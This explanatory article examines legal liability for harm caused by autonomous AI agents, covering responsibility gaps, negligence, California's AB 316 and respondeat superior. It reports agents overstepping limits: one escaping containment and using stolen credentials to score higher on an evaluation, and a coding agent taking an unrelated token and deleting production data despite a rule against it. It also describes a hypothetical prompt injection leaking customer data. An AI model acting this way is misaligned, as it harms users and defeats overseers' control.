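# Legal responsibility for harm done by autonomous AI agents: vicarious liability, command responsibility and organizational fault

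## What a responsibility gap is

People and companies now give software open-ended goals and let it work out the steps. Sometimes the software injures a third party in a way nobody ordered, and it is often unclear who, if anyone, must pay the victim or face punishment. This question falls under criminal law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) and has roots in the philosophy of responsibility.

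Lawyers have turned to older doctrines for an answer. An employer is liable for the wrongs employees commit in the course of their work. A military commander can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. An organization can itself be at fault because of its systems, policies or culture. These doctrines were developed for human wrongdoers, and the law does not treat an AI agent as a person.

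Where no doctrine applies, there may be a responsibility gap. This is a harm for which the law holds no one responsible, although it would hold a person responsible for the same act. The comparison with a person distinguishes these gaps from what lawyers treat as misfortune, such as when lightning burns down a barn and the owner has no one to sue.

### Agents, developers and deployers

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the confusion to the 1970s, when computer scientists began to use the word "agent", and finds that leading companies still emphasize different properties. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes a language model (an AI system that generates text) directing its own processes and tools. Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI acknowledges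 that there is no consensus. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reports that the framework instead relies on common features: some independent planning and action, over several steps, toward a goal that a user defines.

For legal purposes, an AI agent can be defined, much as Singapore defines it, as software that pursues a goal by choosing and taking its own actions, with little step-by-step human direction. The developer builds the AI model or the agent. The deployer sets an agent to work and gives it goals, tools and access. One company can be both. "User" is a looser term. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines a user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so one agent can be another agent's user. A deployer is always a person or organization that a court can summon.

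Lawyers also use "agent" in a much older sense, for a person who acts on another's behalf, such as a broker who signs contracts for a client. That relationship has two parties. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that AI agents involve a third, the developer. Calling software an "agent" does not settle whether it can be one in the legal sense.

Much of the legal difficulty arises because deployers give this software goals instead of instructions for specific acts. A manager who tells a clerk to cancel Tuesday's booking has chosen the cancellation, and if it wrongs someone, the manager's part in it is plain. A person who gives an agent a goal has chosen only the result. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) distinguishes the human's role, deciding what the work is for, from the agent's, deciding how to do it. The paper compares agents with image generators. Nobody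 can predict the exact picture an image generator will make from a prompt, but everybody knows it will make a picture. With an agent, even the kind of action is not settled in advance. An agent that manages a supply chain may negotiate with suppliers, reroute shipments or change the production schedule, and the person who set the goal may learn which only afterwards.

A human check also tends to disappear. In Raji and Bashir's example, a generative system drafts a travel itinerary, while an agent goes on to book it. The traveler, who might have caught a mistake in the draft, now sees the itinerary only after the agent has booked it.

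### The freight broker

We can test each doctrine on an invented example. A freight broker, a firm that arranges transport between shippers and trucking companies, gives an AI agent access to email, payments and the web and tells it to cut shipping costs by 10 percent. The broker is the deployer, and the company that built the agent is the developer. Here are three ways this might go wrong.

- Case A: the agent misreads a contract and cancels a customer's refrigerated load, which spoils.
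- Case B: the agent enters a rival's computer system without permission, to copy the rival's rates.
- Case C: an outsider's message tricks the agent into sending customer data to a stranger.

Nobody at the brokerage ordered any of this. A human employee who did the same things would probably have been careless in Case A and, in most countries, would have committed a crime in Case B. In Case C the outsider is a human wrongdoer, but the victims may never find them. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes an incident similar to Case B, in which a cybersecurity agent escaped its containment and used stolen credentials to enter an unaffiliated company's systems in an attempt to score higher on an evaluation.

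### Civil and criminal responsibility

Civil responsibility is owed to the victim. The customer whose load spoiled sues the broker, and if the claim succeeds, the broker pays damages. The customer usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Criminal responsibility is owed to the public, so the state prosecutes, and it must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction brings punishment and condemnation. Most serious crimes also require a mental element, or *mens rea*, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. One act can lead to both kinds of case. If a human employee had broken into the rival's system, the rival could sue and a prosecutor could bring charges.

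In both branches, people answer mostly for their own fault. For example, a broker who let an untested agent handle customers' contracts might be liable for their own negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable risks.

Vicarious liability is liability for another's wrong, without any fault of one's own. If a delivery company's driver carelessly runs a red light on the job and hits a cyclist, the company pays, however well it chose and trained the driver. But if the driver took every care and the cyclist swerved into the van, the company is not vicariously liable, because the driver committed no tort. Lawyers call this liability derivative because it depends on a tort or crime committed by another person. On the usual view, only a person can commit a tort or crime. The agent in Case A would then have caused a loss without committing a wrong, and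 the broker would have nothing to be vicariously liable for.

### Payment, blame and proof

Writers use "responsibility gap" for several different failures, and a rule that cures one of them may leave the others as they were.

In a payment gap, no one compensates the victim. The customer in Case A has dealings with the broker and may be able to sue on a contract without proving carelessness. The rival in Case B has no contract with the broker, so it needs a rule that makes someone liable to strangers, and the liable party must be able to pay.

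In a blame gap, no one can justly be blamed or punished. Case B is the clearest example. The crime of breaking into a computer system normally requires that the accused knew the access was unauthorized. Neither the broker nor the developer knew of the intrusion, and courts have no accepted way to find a guilty mind in software. The gap remains even if the rival is compensated, since a human intruder would have stood trial for the same act.

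In a proof gap, someone may well be at fault, but the victim cannot show who caused the harm. One way to approach the problem is to examine the agent's parts separately. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes the coordinating program from the language model it consults and the tools through which it acts. The model is causally responsible for its recommendation, the coordinating program for carrying it out, and the configuration of the tools for allowing the access. In Case A, the error might lie in the model's reading of the contract, in the program that acted on that reading without a check, or in a booking tool that accepted the cancellation too easily, and each of these parts may have come from a different company.

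Mukherjee and Chang doubt that anyone can draw such lines in practice. They argue that the user's prompts and the agent's choices shape one another as the work goes on, until nobody can reliably attribute each element to the human or the machine, a problem they call "unmappability". This view is probably too pessimistic for Case A, where a log may well show the misread clause. Case C is harder, because the outsider's wording, the model's susceptibility to it and the broker's decision to give the agent customer data all contributed. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether the owner, the user who triggers the behavior or the deploying organization should be responsible in such cases, and warns that responsibility becomes even more diffuse when agents trigger one another.

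### The argument for a gap

The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). The paper's argument starts from the premise that a person can justly be held responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it and knew the relevant facts, so that she could use them to choose among real alternatives.

For ordinary machines, the condition always either identifies someone responsible or shows that the event was an accident. If the machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible, because the manual told her what the machine would do and so gave her control over it. If the machine doesn't work that way, the manufacturer is responsible. A person who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. When a remotely operated Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes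 to arrive, Matthias blames nobody, and society bears the loss.

The next premise is that learning machines break this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own parameters since installation. The manufacturer also cannot eliminate such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. The designers of a neural network cannot check it line by line, as programmers can check a program they wrote, because its knowledge is stored in numerical weights. They can only test it from outside. An autonomous agent also acts where its maker cannot observe it.

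If responsibility requires control and knowledge, and nobody has enough of either, nobody can justly be held responsible for what the machine does. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines and concluded that morality and legislation would have to find a way to deal with this gap.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar point by elimination. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have signaled their surrender, an act for which a human pilot would face a war crimes charge. The programmers may have warned the military of the system's limits, and in any case it can make choices they did not predict, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for children who have left their care. The commanding officer's orders influenced the machine but did not determine its choice of target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it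 can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough to escape their commanders' control but not enough to bear responsibility themselves. Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it.

The freight broker's agent may not learn on the job as the elevator does, but the argument still largely holds, because no developer can check every possible input in advance. Hilbert estimates that about 10 to the power of 640,000 different inputs could fit in a single full-length prompt to GPT-4. Deployers often know less than developers. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what agents could do, and some misunderstood when a human had to take over.

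The argument's weak point is its opening condition, that responsibility requires control and knowledge. Matthias deals with moral and legal responsibility together, but control and knowledge are much more plausible as conditions for blame than for payment. Courts regularly make people pay for outcomes they neither controlled nor foresaw. For example, a delivery company pays for its driver's mistake, and under strict liability a party pays for harm whether or not it took reasonable care. If the argument is sound, it establishes a blame gap, but it does not show that the victim must go unpaid.

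### The skeptics

Skeptics usually attack the premise about learning machines. They accept that nobody can predict everything such a system will do, but reply that somebody always chose to use it, often knowing that it was unpredictable. Sparrow had already considered the military form of this reply. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target and is responsible for the people they kill, so the same could be said of an officer who uses a robot weapon. Sparrow responds that a shell does not choose where to land, and that the more a weapon does choose, the less fair it is to blame the officer.

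Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) are less forgiving in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. In their view, a commander with enough knowledge and training who consciously deploys an unpredictable system can be culpable for the civilian deaths it causes. So can a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behavior. Even Matthias allowed, in a footnote, that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings.

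Hilbert, who gives the fullest recent version of this reply, argues that human intention enters at every layer of an AI system. People chose the training objective and the data, and decided where to deploy the system and with what safeguards. A user wrote the prompt, and someone had a duty to monitor the system afterward. Courts can trace these choices and apportion liability among the people who made them. Hilbert grants that people rarely intend the harmful output, and that hard cases remain, such as how to divide liability and how to prove fault inside an opaque model.

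That last concession matters in Case B. The broker wanted costs to fall by 10 percent, chose the agent and gave it web access. If those choices were careless, the broker can be held responsible for carelessness. But a human employee who broke into the rival's system would be held responsible for a deliberate crime, and nothing the broker did amounts to that. The skeptics judge the deployer's decision instead of the agent's act, which helps the rival if that decision was bad, but not if the broker took every sensible precaution.

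Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, accept this result. They argue that either the harm is blameless or the blame passes indirectly to designers, manufacturers or regulators, and that nothing is missing in either case. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a related argument from Simpson and Müller, who point out that society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone took reasonable precautions. The comparison fits Case A better than Case B, because a bridge collapse has no human equivalent, whereas people do break into competitors' computers and go to court for it. The comparison also assumes that everyone knows which precautions are reasonable, which is still disputed for AI agents.

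Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the problem is too many responsible people. In Kiener's view, anyone who causes a harm they had an obligation to guard against must answer for it, even if they were not at fault. For example, a careful truck driver who runs over a child owes the parents an explanation. When an AI system drives the truck, many of the people who developed, tested and used it may owe one too. Kiener distinguishes this moral duty from legal liability, so the customer in Case A might receive several explanations but no money.

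Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that both camps have concentrated on one problem out of four, the culpability gap, or blame gap, that Matthias and Sparrow described. A gap in moral accountability arises when people can no longer explain their own decisions, like a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis and cannot give the patient reasons for it. A gap in public accountability arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a government agency, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software. A gap in active responsibility arises when engineers or managers do not see, or do not care about, their duty to prevent harm. None of these gaps requires a learning machine. Large bureaucracies have long caused harms to which so many people contributed that no individual was clearly to blame, which political theorists call the problem of many hands.

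This division gives reason to doubt that a payment rule alone can solve the problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the hope that it can "legal solutionism". Liability rules do not cover risky conduct that happened to hurt nobody, and a company that can easily afford the damages may not change its behavior. For example, a broker who pays for one spoiled load and insures against the next has little reason to take away the agent's power to cancel bookings.

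## Negligence by the deployer

Those who doubt that there is a responsibility gap argue that the deployer is responsible for deciding to use an agent, whatever the agent then did. Negligence law also focuses on the deployer's decision, so the victim does not have to show that the software committed a wrong.

A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the loss, and that the loss was foreseeable enough for the law to compensate. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI lawsuits, illustrates this with a hypothetical company, XYZ Corp., that makes navigation software for driverless cars. XYZ owes the public a duty to make a reasonably safe product. It breaches that duty when, to save money, it skips tests of how the software handles construction zones. A car then misreads an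 unmarked road closure and accelerates into a pedestrian. The crash would not have happened without the defect, and road closures are common enough that XYZ should have foreseen the danger.

XYZ, as a developer, could have fixed the software, but the freight broker usually cannot alter the model behind its agent. A court would instead judge the broker on which agent it chose, which accounts and tools it connected, and which actions it required a person to approve.

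The fullest guidance in England is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), a legal statement on harm that nobody caused deliberately. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published it on July 7, 2026. The statement does not bind courts, but few AI cases have reached them. The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between businesses, with negligence as the main fallback. It also thinks a careless deployer, or the developer of a narrow application, is more likely to be liable than the developer of a general-purpose model, who can rarely foresee each use. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls the companies between the model developer and the customer the "squeezed middle", because they may be unable to pass their liability up the chain.

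### Selection, supervision and entrustment

Courts can already hold people liable for their own carelessness when they delegate. An employer who hires a driver without checking for a license may be liable for negligent selection, and one who ignores repeated complaints about that driver may be liable for negligent supervision. Negligent entrustment covers a person who hands something dangerous to someone plainly unfit to use it, such as an owner who lends a car to a drunk friend.

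These rules fit AI agents only by analogy. Some American courts allow a claim for negligent hiring or supervision only if the employee committed a tort, and software cannot commit one. A victim can avoid this problem by suing for ordinary negligence in the use of a tool. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reports that the taskforce, in its January 2026 draft, expected courts to see AI as a tool in many cases.

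The taskforce's examples follow the same pattern. A lawyer or doctor is likely to be negligent if they use a new or untested system without investigating it first, or fail to check its output. Putting a client's confidential information into a system that does not keep it secure is also likely to be negligent. The closest parallel to entrustment is giving an agent access. A broker who gives an agent the company's payment credentials gives it the means to do damage, and should know whether it is fit to hold them.

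Supervision is harder to define for software that nobody can fully predict. The taskforce acknowledged in its draft that it is easier to require monitoring of an autonomous system than to carry it out. It suggested that courts might sometimes accept a limit to what a professional can check, and might sometimes conclude that the professional should not have used AI at all. A broker who says that no one could have supervised the agent adequately may therefore be admitting that it was careless to let the agent cancel bookings.

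### What the deployer must foresee

Courts have long required only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. A stricter test would let deployers escape liability nearly always, because almost no one who gives an agent a broad goal can predict its exact steps. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy of eight took a lamp inside, it fell, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed the claim because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, even though nobody could have expected the explosion.

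Negligence liability is limited to the kinds of harm that were reasonably foreseeable. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's engineers carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil later caught fire and damaged a wharf. The court accepted that they could not reasonably have known the oil would burn on water. They were therefore not liable for the fire, even though they should have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf.

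Causation is a further difficulty, because the agent's own choice comes between the deployer's carelessness and the harm, and a court may find that a later event like this breaks the chain of causation. A knife manufacturer is not normally liable for a stabbing because the criminal made an independent decision, and a deployer could argue that the agent did too.

The taskforce largely rejects this argument. It considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for harm caused by an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, describes the analogy behind this view. A child's act, even a deliberate one, does not usually break the chain of causation, so an adult who carelessly leaves matches with a small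 child cannot avoid liability on the ground that the child chose to light one. As a matter of policy, courts also prefer not to leave a victim with nobody to sue.

This conclusion concerns only causation, so the victim must still show that the deployer was careless. It also refers to the kind of *act*, whereas *Hughes* depended on the kind of *harm*, and a foreseeable kind of harm can result from an unforeseeable kind of act. For example, the broker should foresee that a bad booking may spoil a load, but might not foresee that the agent would cause the spoilage by impersonating the customer to get a cheaper rate.

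Foreseeability therefore depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the act. "Entering a rival's computer system to copy freight rates" is hard to foresee, while "using access that nobody authorized" is much easier. Lawyers read the statement differently on this point. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that greater autonomy makes a developer's liability more likely. A&O Shearman notes that the taskforce concedes courts may struggle, at higher levels of autonomy, to impose liability on AI providers without developing the law. Both can be right, because a deployer who gives an agent more freedom has more reason to expect trouble in general but is less able to foresee any particular form of it. The broader description seems better, because a deployer chooses precautions against types of conduct, such as unauthorized access, and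 not against single incidents.

### California's AB 316

California has barred the same argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316 took effect on January 1, 2026 and applies to civil lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under FindLaw's text of the *California Code, Civil Code*, such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Under this law, the broker in Case B could not defend itself by arguing that the agent, not the broker, chose to break in.

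The defendant may still raise its other defenses and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and whether someone else was partly at fault. Legislators added this list in September 2025, after TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce warned that judges might otherwise exclude any evidence about how the AI worked.

AB 316 removes one defense but creates no liability of its own. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) states that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their case. Under AB 316, the pedestrian in the XYZ example would win by showing that the company's design or testing was flawed, whatever the car "decided". If XYZ had tested properly, AB 316 would not help the pedestrian prove negligence.

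Its practical effect may be small, because hardly anyone had relied on the defense. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes the defense as theoretical and unlikely to succeed. The bill's scope is also somewhat unclear. The Assembly's analysis of the final bill says it would stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, yet the text expressly allows evidence on foreseeability. Most likely, the broker may not argue that "the agent did it", but may argue that no careful broker would have expected an agent to do this. Lawyers for deployers will presumably switch to the second argument, which leaves California close to the position the UK taskforce expects English courts to reach.

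### The PocketOS deletion

An incident in April 2026 shows what careless access and supervision can look like. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. It was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system for testing. The agent ran into a credential problem and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

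To do this it needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data. One command erased the production database in nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so the command erased those too, and the latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Abdelwahab later reported on Railway's blog that the company had recovered all the data.

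Crane blames Cursor and Railway, but online commenters largely blamed Crane, as Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*. Crane has a reasonable case that PocketOS took care in selecting the agent. The company paid for a leading model and gave the agent written safety rules, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested.

PocketOS's defence is weaker on access. The agent could read a token that allowed it to destroy live data, although its task concerned only the test environment. Crane replies that Railway never warned PocketOS how powerful the token was. That may excuse some ignorance, but a careful company would probably check what a credential can do before leaving it where software that runs commands by itself can read it. PocketOS also had no recent backup outside Railway, although Railway's documentation stated that wiping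 a volume deletes its backups.

The main supervisory precaution was a written instruction, which the agent disregarded. Crane concedes, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." No one could have stepped in during those nine seconds. When an agent acts this fast, watching it is not enough, and reasonable supervision has to mean blocking certain actions in advance or requiring approval for them.

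Crane also lists earlier incidents in which Cursor agents deleted users' files, at least once after an explicit instruction to stop. The list helps a claim against Cursor, but it would also help a claim against PocketOS, because it tends to show that destructive acts of this kind were foreseeable. After the publicity, any company that connects a coding agent to live data will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen such harm.

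Other companies share the responsibility. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. A California court could weigh evidence of Railway's and Cursor's fault alongside PocketOS's. AB 316 would only stop any of the three companies from blaming the agent's autonomy.

After the deletion, the agent wrote what Crane calls a confession, listing the rules it had broken. A court should treat this text with caution, because a language model can write a plausible account of its reasons whether or not the account is accurate. The record of the command, the location of the token and the lack of an approval step are much better evidence.

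### The freight broker's three cases

Case A is the easiest for the victim. The broker owes the customer a duty of care, and probably has duties under a contract as well. Misreading a contract is an ordinary error that any deployer should expect from an agent. The court would ask whether the broker had tested the agent on its own contracts and whether a person had to approve cancellations of perishable loads. If not, the customer should win. The damages might be lower if the customer saw the cancellation and did nothing, since the taskforce lists failure to intervene when errors first appear as an example of contributory negligence.

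In Case B the broker would argue that a cost-cutting agent had no reason to hack anyone. That argument is weaker now that agents have a record of seeking access nobody gave them. The PocketOS agent took a credential from an unrelated file, and the cybersecurity agent in Hilbert's example broke in with stolen credentials. A court might still expect more foresight from a firm running a cybersecurity agent than from a freight broker. The rival's claim would be stronger if the broker had given the agent unrestricted web access and tools for running code, since it needed neither to compare freight rates.

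Case C involves a human wrongdoer, which would normally favor the broker. The taskforce thinks a deployer is unlikely to be liable for misuse by a bad actor, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the deployer could and should have prevented the misuse. The exception may well apply here, because malicious messages are a known hazard for agents that read email, and the broker could have kept customer data away from the agent or blocked it from sending files to unknown addresses.

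A claim about access is also easier to prove than a claim about the model's reasoning. The customers in Case C need to show only that the agent could not have sent their data without access to it, not why the message fooled the agent.

### Losses that stay with the victim

Some negligence claims will still fail. If the broker chose a suitable agent, tested it, limited its access and kept a person in charge of risky steps, it has not breached its duty. In English law the loss then "lies where it falls", with the victim, unless a contract or a special rule provides otherwise. One such rule is the non-delegable duty, which a hospital owes its patients and an employer owes its workers. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a party with such a duty is likely to be liable for AI harm that falls within it, even if the party was not negligent. The freight broker probably owes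 no such duty to its rival, so a careful broker would pay nothing in Case B, whereas strict liability could make it pay.

Other victims will be unable to prove a breach that did occur. The customer in Case A may suspect that better testing would have caught the error, but proving it means showing what a differently tested agent would have done. If a defendant failed to keep records it should have kept, English judges can read the victim's evidence generously. Experts can also rerun the task with other inputs or safeguards. Where several careless parties each contributed to the damage, the victim may need to show only that one party's contribution was material. In *Fairchild*, an asbestos case, judges went further and accepted proof that the defendant had increased the risk, but courts have not extended that approach beyond personal injury. Even with this help, some victims will be unable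 to prove their case, especially those who cannot first show that anybody was careless.

The third limit is that negligence law protects people from injury and property from damage far more readily than it protects income. In England a claimant who has suffered only financial loss must generally show a special relationship in which the defendant assumed responsibility toward them. American states have comparable restrictions. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses recover income they had lost after a gas leak near Los Angeles, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property.

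AI agents that work with bookings, prices and accounts will mostly cause financial losses. The spoiled food in Case A is damaged property, but the rival in Case B has lost only a commercial advantage and perhaps the cost of an investigation. Because its loss is purely financial and it has no relationship with the broker, an ordinary negligence claim may fail even if the broker was grossly careless. The rental companies that used PocketOS could rely on their contract with it. A traveler who missed a flight because the rental desk had no record of the car would have no such contract, and probably no negligence claim against PocketOS either.

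## Respondeat superior and the AI agent as employee

The rival in Case B would have a much better claim if a human clerk had broken into its system. It could sue the clerk over the intrusion itself under computer misuse statutes or trade secret law, which avoid most of the limits that negligence law places on financial loss. It could also make the broker pay for what the clerk did, even if the broker had chosen, trained and supervised the clerk perfectly. This rule is respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), the form of vicarious liability that applies to employers.

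The Wisconsin Supreme Court has called respondeat superior an exception to a system of liability based on fault, and courts have given several reasons for it. An employer profits from its workers' work and should therefore pay for the harm that work causes. It can buy insurance more easily than its workers can, and it will probably choose and train them more carefully if it has to pay for their mistakes. Many workers also have too few assets to pay the damages they may owe. These reasons apply at least as strongly to AI agents, which *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) describes as "inherently insolvent". The elements of the rule are harder to apply to AI agents, because courts worked them out for human employees.

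### Control, a tort and scope

The victim must first show an employment relationship, and the main sign of one is control. Courts often follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law. It defines an employee as an agent whose principal, the person for whom the agent acts, controls or has the right to control the manner and means of the work. Pay is not essential, so it does not matter that software earns no wage. A charity, for example, can be liable for a volunteer driver.

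The victim must also show that the employee committed a tort. In *Convit v. Wilson* (2009), the District of Columbia's highest court repeated that an employer's liability under this rule cannot exceed that of the employee, who is the only active wrongdoer.

Finally, the tort must fall within the scope of employment. A driver who hits a cyclist while delivering parcels is acting within that scope, but one who hits a cyclist after borrowing the van on a Sunday to move a friend's furniture usually is not.

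The rule does not cover independent contractors, who agree to produce a result and decide for themselves how to produce it. A homeowner who hires a roofing firm is not normally vicariously liable when a roofer drops a tile on a passer-by. Barclays Bank sent job applicants to a doctor for medical examinations, and many later alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that the bank was not vicariously liable, because the doctor was in business on his own account.

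If an AI agent fits either category, it is closer to an employee than to a contractor. The test is whether the employer has the *right* to control the work, even if the employer never uses it. A deployer may set a goal and leave the steps to the software, as a client does with a contractor, but the broker can rewrite its agent's instructions, take away its tools or switch it off at any moment. That is more control than an employer has over a clerk. The contractor exception is also easier to accept when the contractor has a business, and probably insurance, so that the victim can sue someone else, but an AI agent has neither.

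### Software is not a person

Under the Restatement of Agency, an AI system cannot be an employee or any other kind of agent, because an agent must be a person, and a person must be able to hold rights and owe duties. The official commentary excludes animals, inanimate objects and computer programs, and it classes programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way its user did not anticipate, the user's legal position is the same as with any other malfunctioning instrument. On this view, a freight broker whose AI agent cancels the wrong load is in the same position as one whose telephone system drops a customer's call.

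Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, states the objection: "Only people act; and algorithms are not people." The most direct way around it would be to grant AI legal personhood, but Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, cite statutes in Idaho and Utah that forbid this.

This obstacle is probably the easier of the two to overcome. The Restatement does not bind courts, and its drafters were thinking of the programs of 2006. The law has also held people liable for the acts of those it did not treat as persons. Mukherjee and Chang describe how Roman law denied slaves personhood but held masters liable for their slaves' business dealings. A master was liable in full if he had ordered the transaction, and otherwise up to the value of the *peculium*, a fund he had given the slave to manage. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) suggests that agency law can help decide who is liable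 when an AI agent exceeds its authority, even though it generally concerns one human acting for another.

A court or legislature could therefore apply the rule of employer liability to software without making software a legal person, but it would still have to decide which of the software's acts count as wrongs.

### Software owes no duties

O'Keefe (2025) explains this second obstacle in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization. A tort requires the breach of a legal duty, and the law imposes duties only on persons, so an AI agent cannot commit a tort for which its deployer would be liable. O'Keefe says telling AI systems to follow the law is currently like telling cows to follow it.

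This seems right as a description of current law, but it rules out vicarious liability in the cases where it would be useful, when the broker was careful and the victim has few other claims. A victim of a careless broker can sue for that carelessness and does not need vicarious liability.

O'Keefe sees two ways to supply the missing wrong. The law could impose actual duties on AI agents, so that an agent could break the law just as a person can. Or courts could use a fiction and treat an agent's act as unlawful if a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. Lawyers already reason this way about immunity. Nobody can prosecute the King of England, but we can still call his acts lawful or unlawful by imagining that he could be prosecuted.

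### What would replace the employee's negligence

A human employee's harmful conduct usually counts as a tort because a reasonable person would have taken more care. Each proposal for extending respondeat superior to AI agents has to replace that test, and the replacements differ a good deal.

Lior's 2020 article proposes that the principal of an AI agent be strictly liable for the damage the agent causes, whether or not anyone in the agent's position could have avoided it. One reason is that courts applying negligence law consider whether each act was careful but rarely how many acts there should have been. A broker whose agent handles 10,000 bookings a day will cause more accidents than one whose agent handles ten, even if both agents are equally good. Strict liability gives the busier broker a reason to consider whether the extra bookings are worth the cost of the additional accidents.

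For Lior, the principal is whoever is best able to monitor, supervise and direct the agent in the circumstances. That may be the designer while a system is new, and the owner or operator once its use is widespread. If several parties share control, the victim can recover the whole loss from any of them. In Lior's example, a security robot runs over an infant in a shopping mall's parking lot. The mall sent the robot on patrol and could watch it, so the mall would normally pay. A programmer who knew of the malfunction and failed to update the software would also be liable.

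Lior's rule goes well beyond an employer's liability for human employees. Under it, a delivery company would have to pay a cyclist who swerved into its self-driving van. That may be a good rule, but the employment analogy does not justify it, because employers do not pay for accidents that their employees could not have avoided. Lior partly concedes this, writing that the analogy's imperfect fit shows the importance of the strict liability behind it. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) makes the more modest claim that AI has not yet displaced respondeat superior or other traditional tort doctrines.

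Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, keeps closer to the original rule. Diamantis argues that some corporations are automating work partly to reduce their liability, because they are liable for their employees but not clearly for their software. The paper proposes treating an algorithm as an employee if a corporation has substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. The corporation would then be liable as if the algorithm were a human employee. The missing standard is therefore the one that already applies to people in the same job. In Case A, a court would ask whether a competent freight clerk would have misread the contract.

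The main advantage of treating an AI agent as an employee is that replacing a person with software would not change the employer's liability. Employers already pay for a single careless act by an excellent employee, so the same standard can apply to an agent that makes far fewer mistakes than any clerk, though it may seem harsh.

The comparison becomes strained when no human could have done what the agent did. O'Keefe expects that agents will soon copy themselves, delegate work to the copies and deal with hundreds of people at once. The broker's agent might cancel 3,000 loads in a minute, where each cancellation makes sense alone but together they leave a city short of food. A court would learn little by asking what a careful clerk would have done, because no clerk could have caused the problem. Diamantis (2023), in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, lists criteria for judging models of vicarious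 liability, including good outcomes, a realistic chance of adoption and values such as explainability, and finds that most of the available models fail them.

Copyright, free speech and criminal law often make liability depend on what the actor intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin argue that if AI agents have no intentions, a deployer might escape liability by using one. They would hold AI agents, and the people and companies that use them, to objective standards, which judge conduct without asking what anyone intended. The standard could be negligence or strict liability, or the highest level of care if the agent does the work of a fiduciary, such as a trustee who invests other people's savings. They share Diamantis's concern for parity and argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

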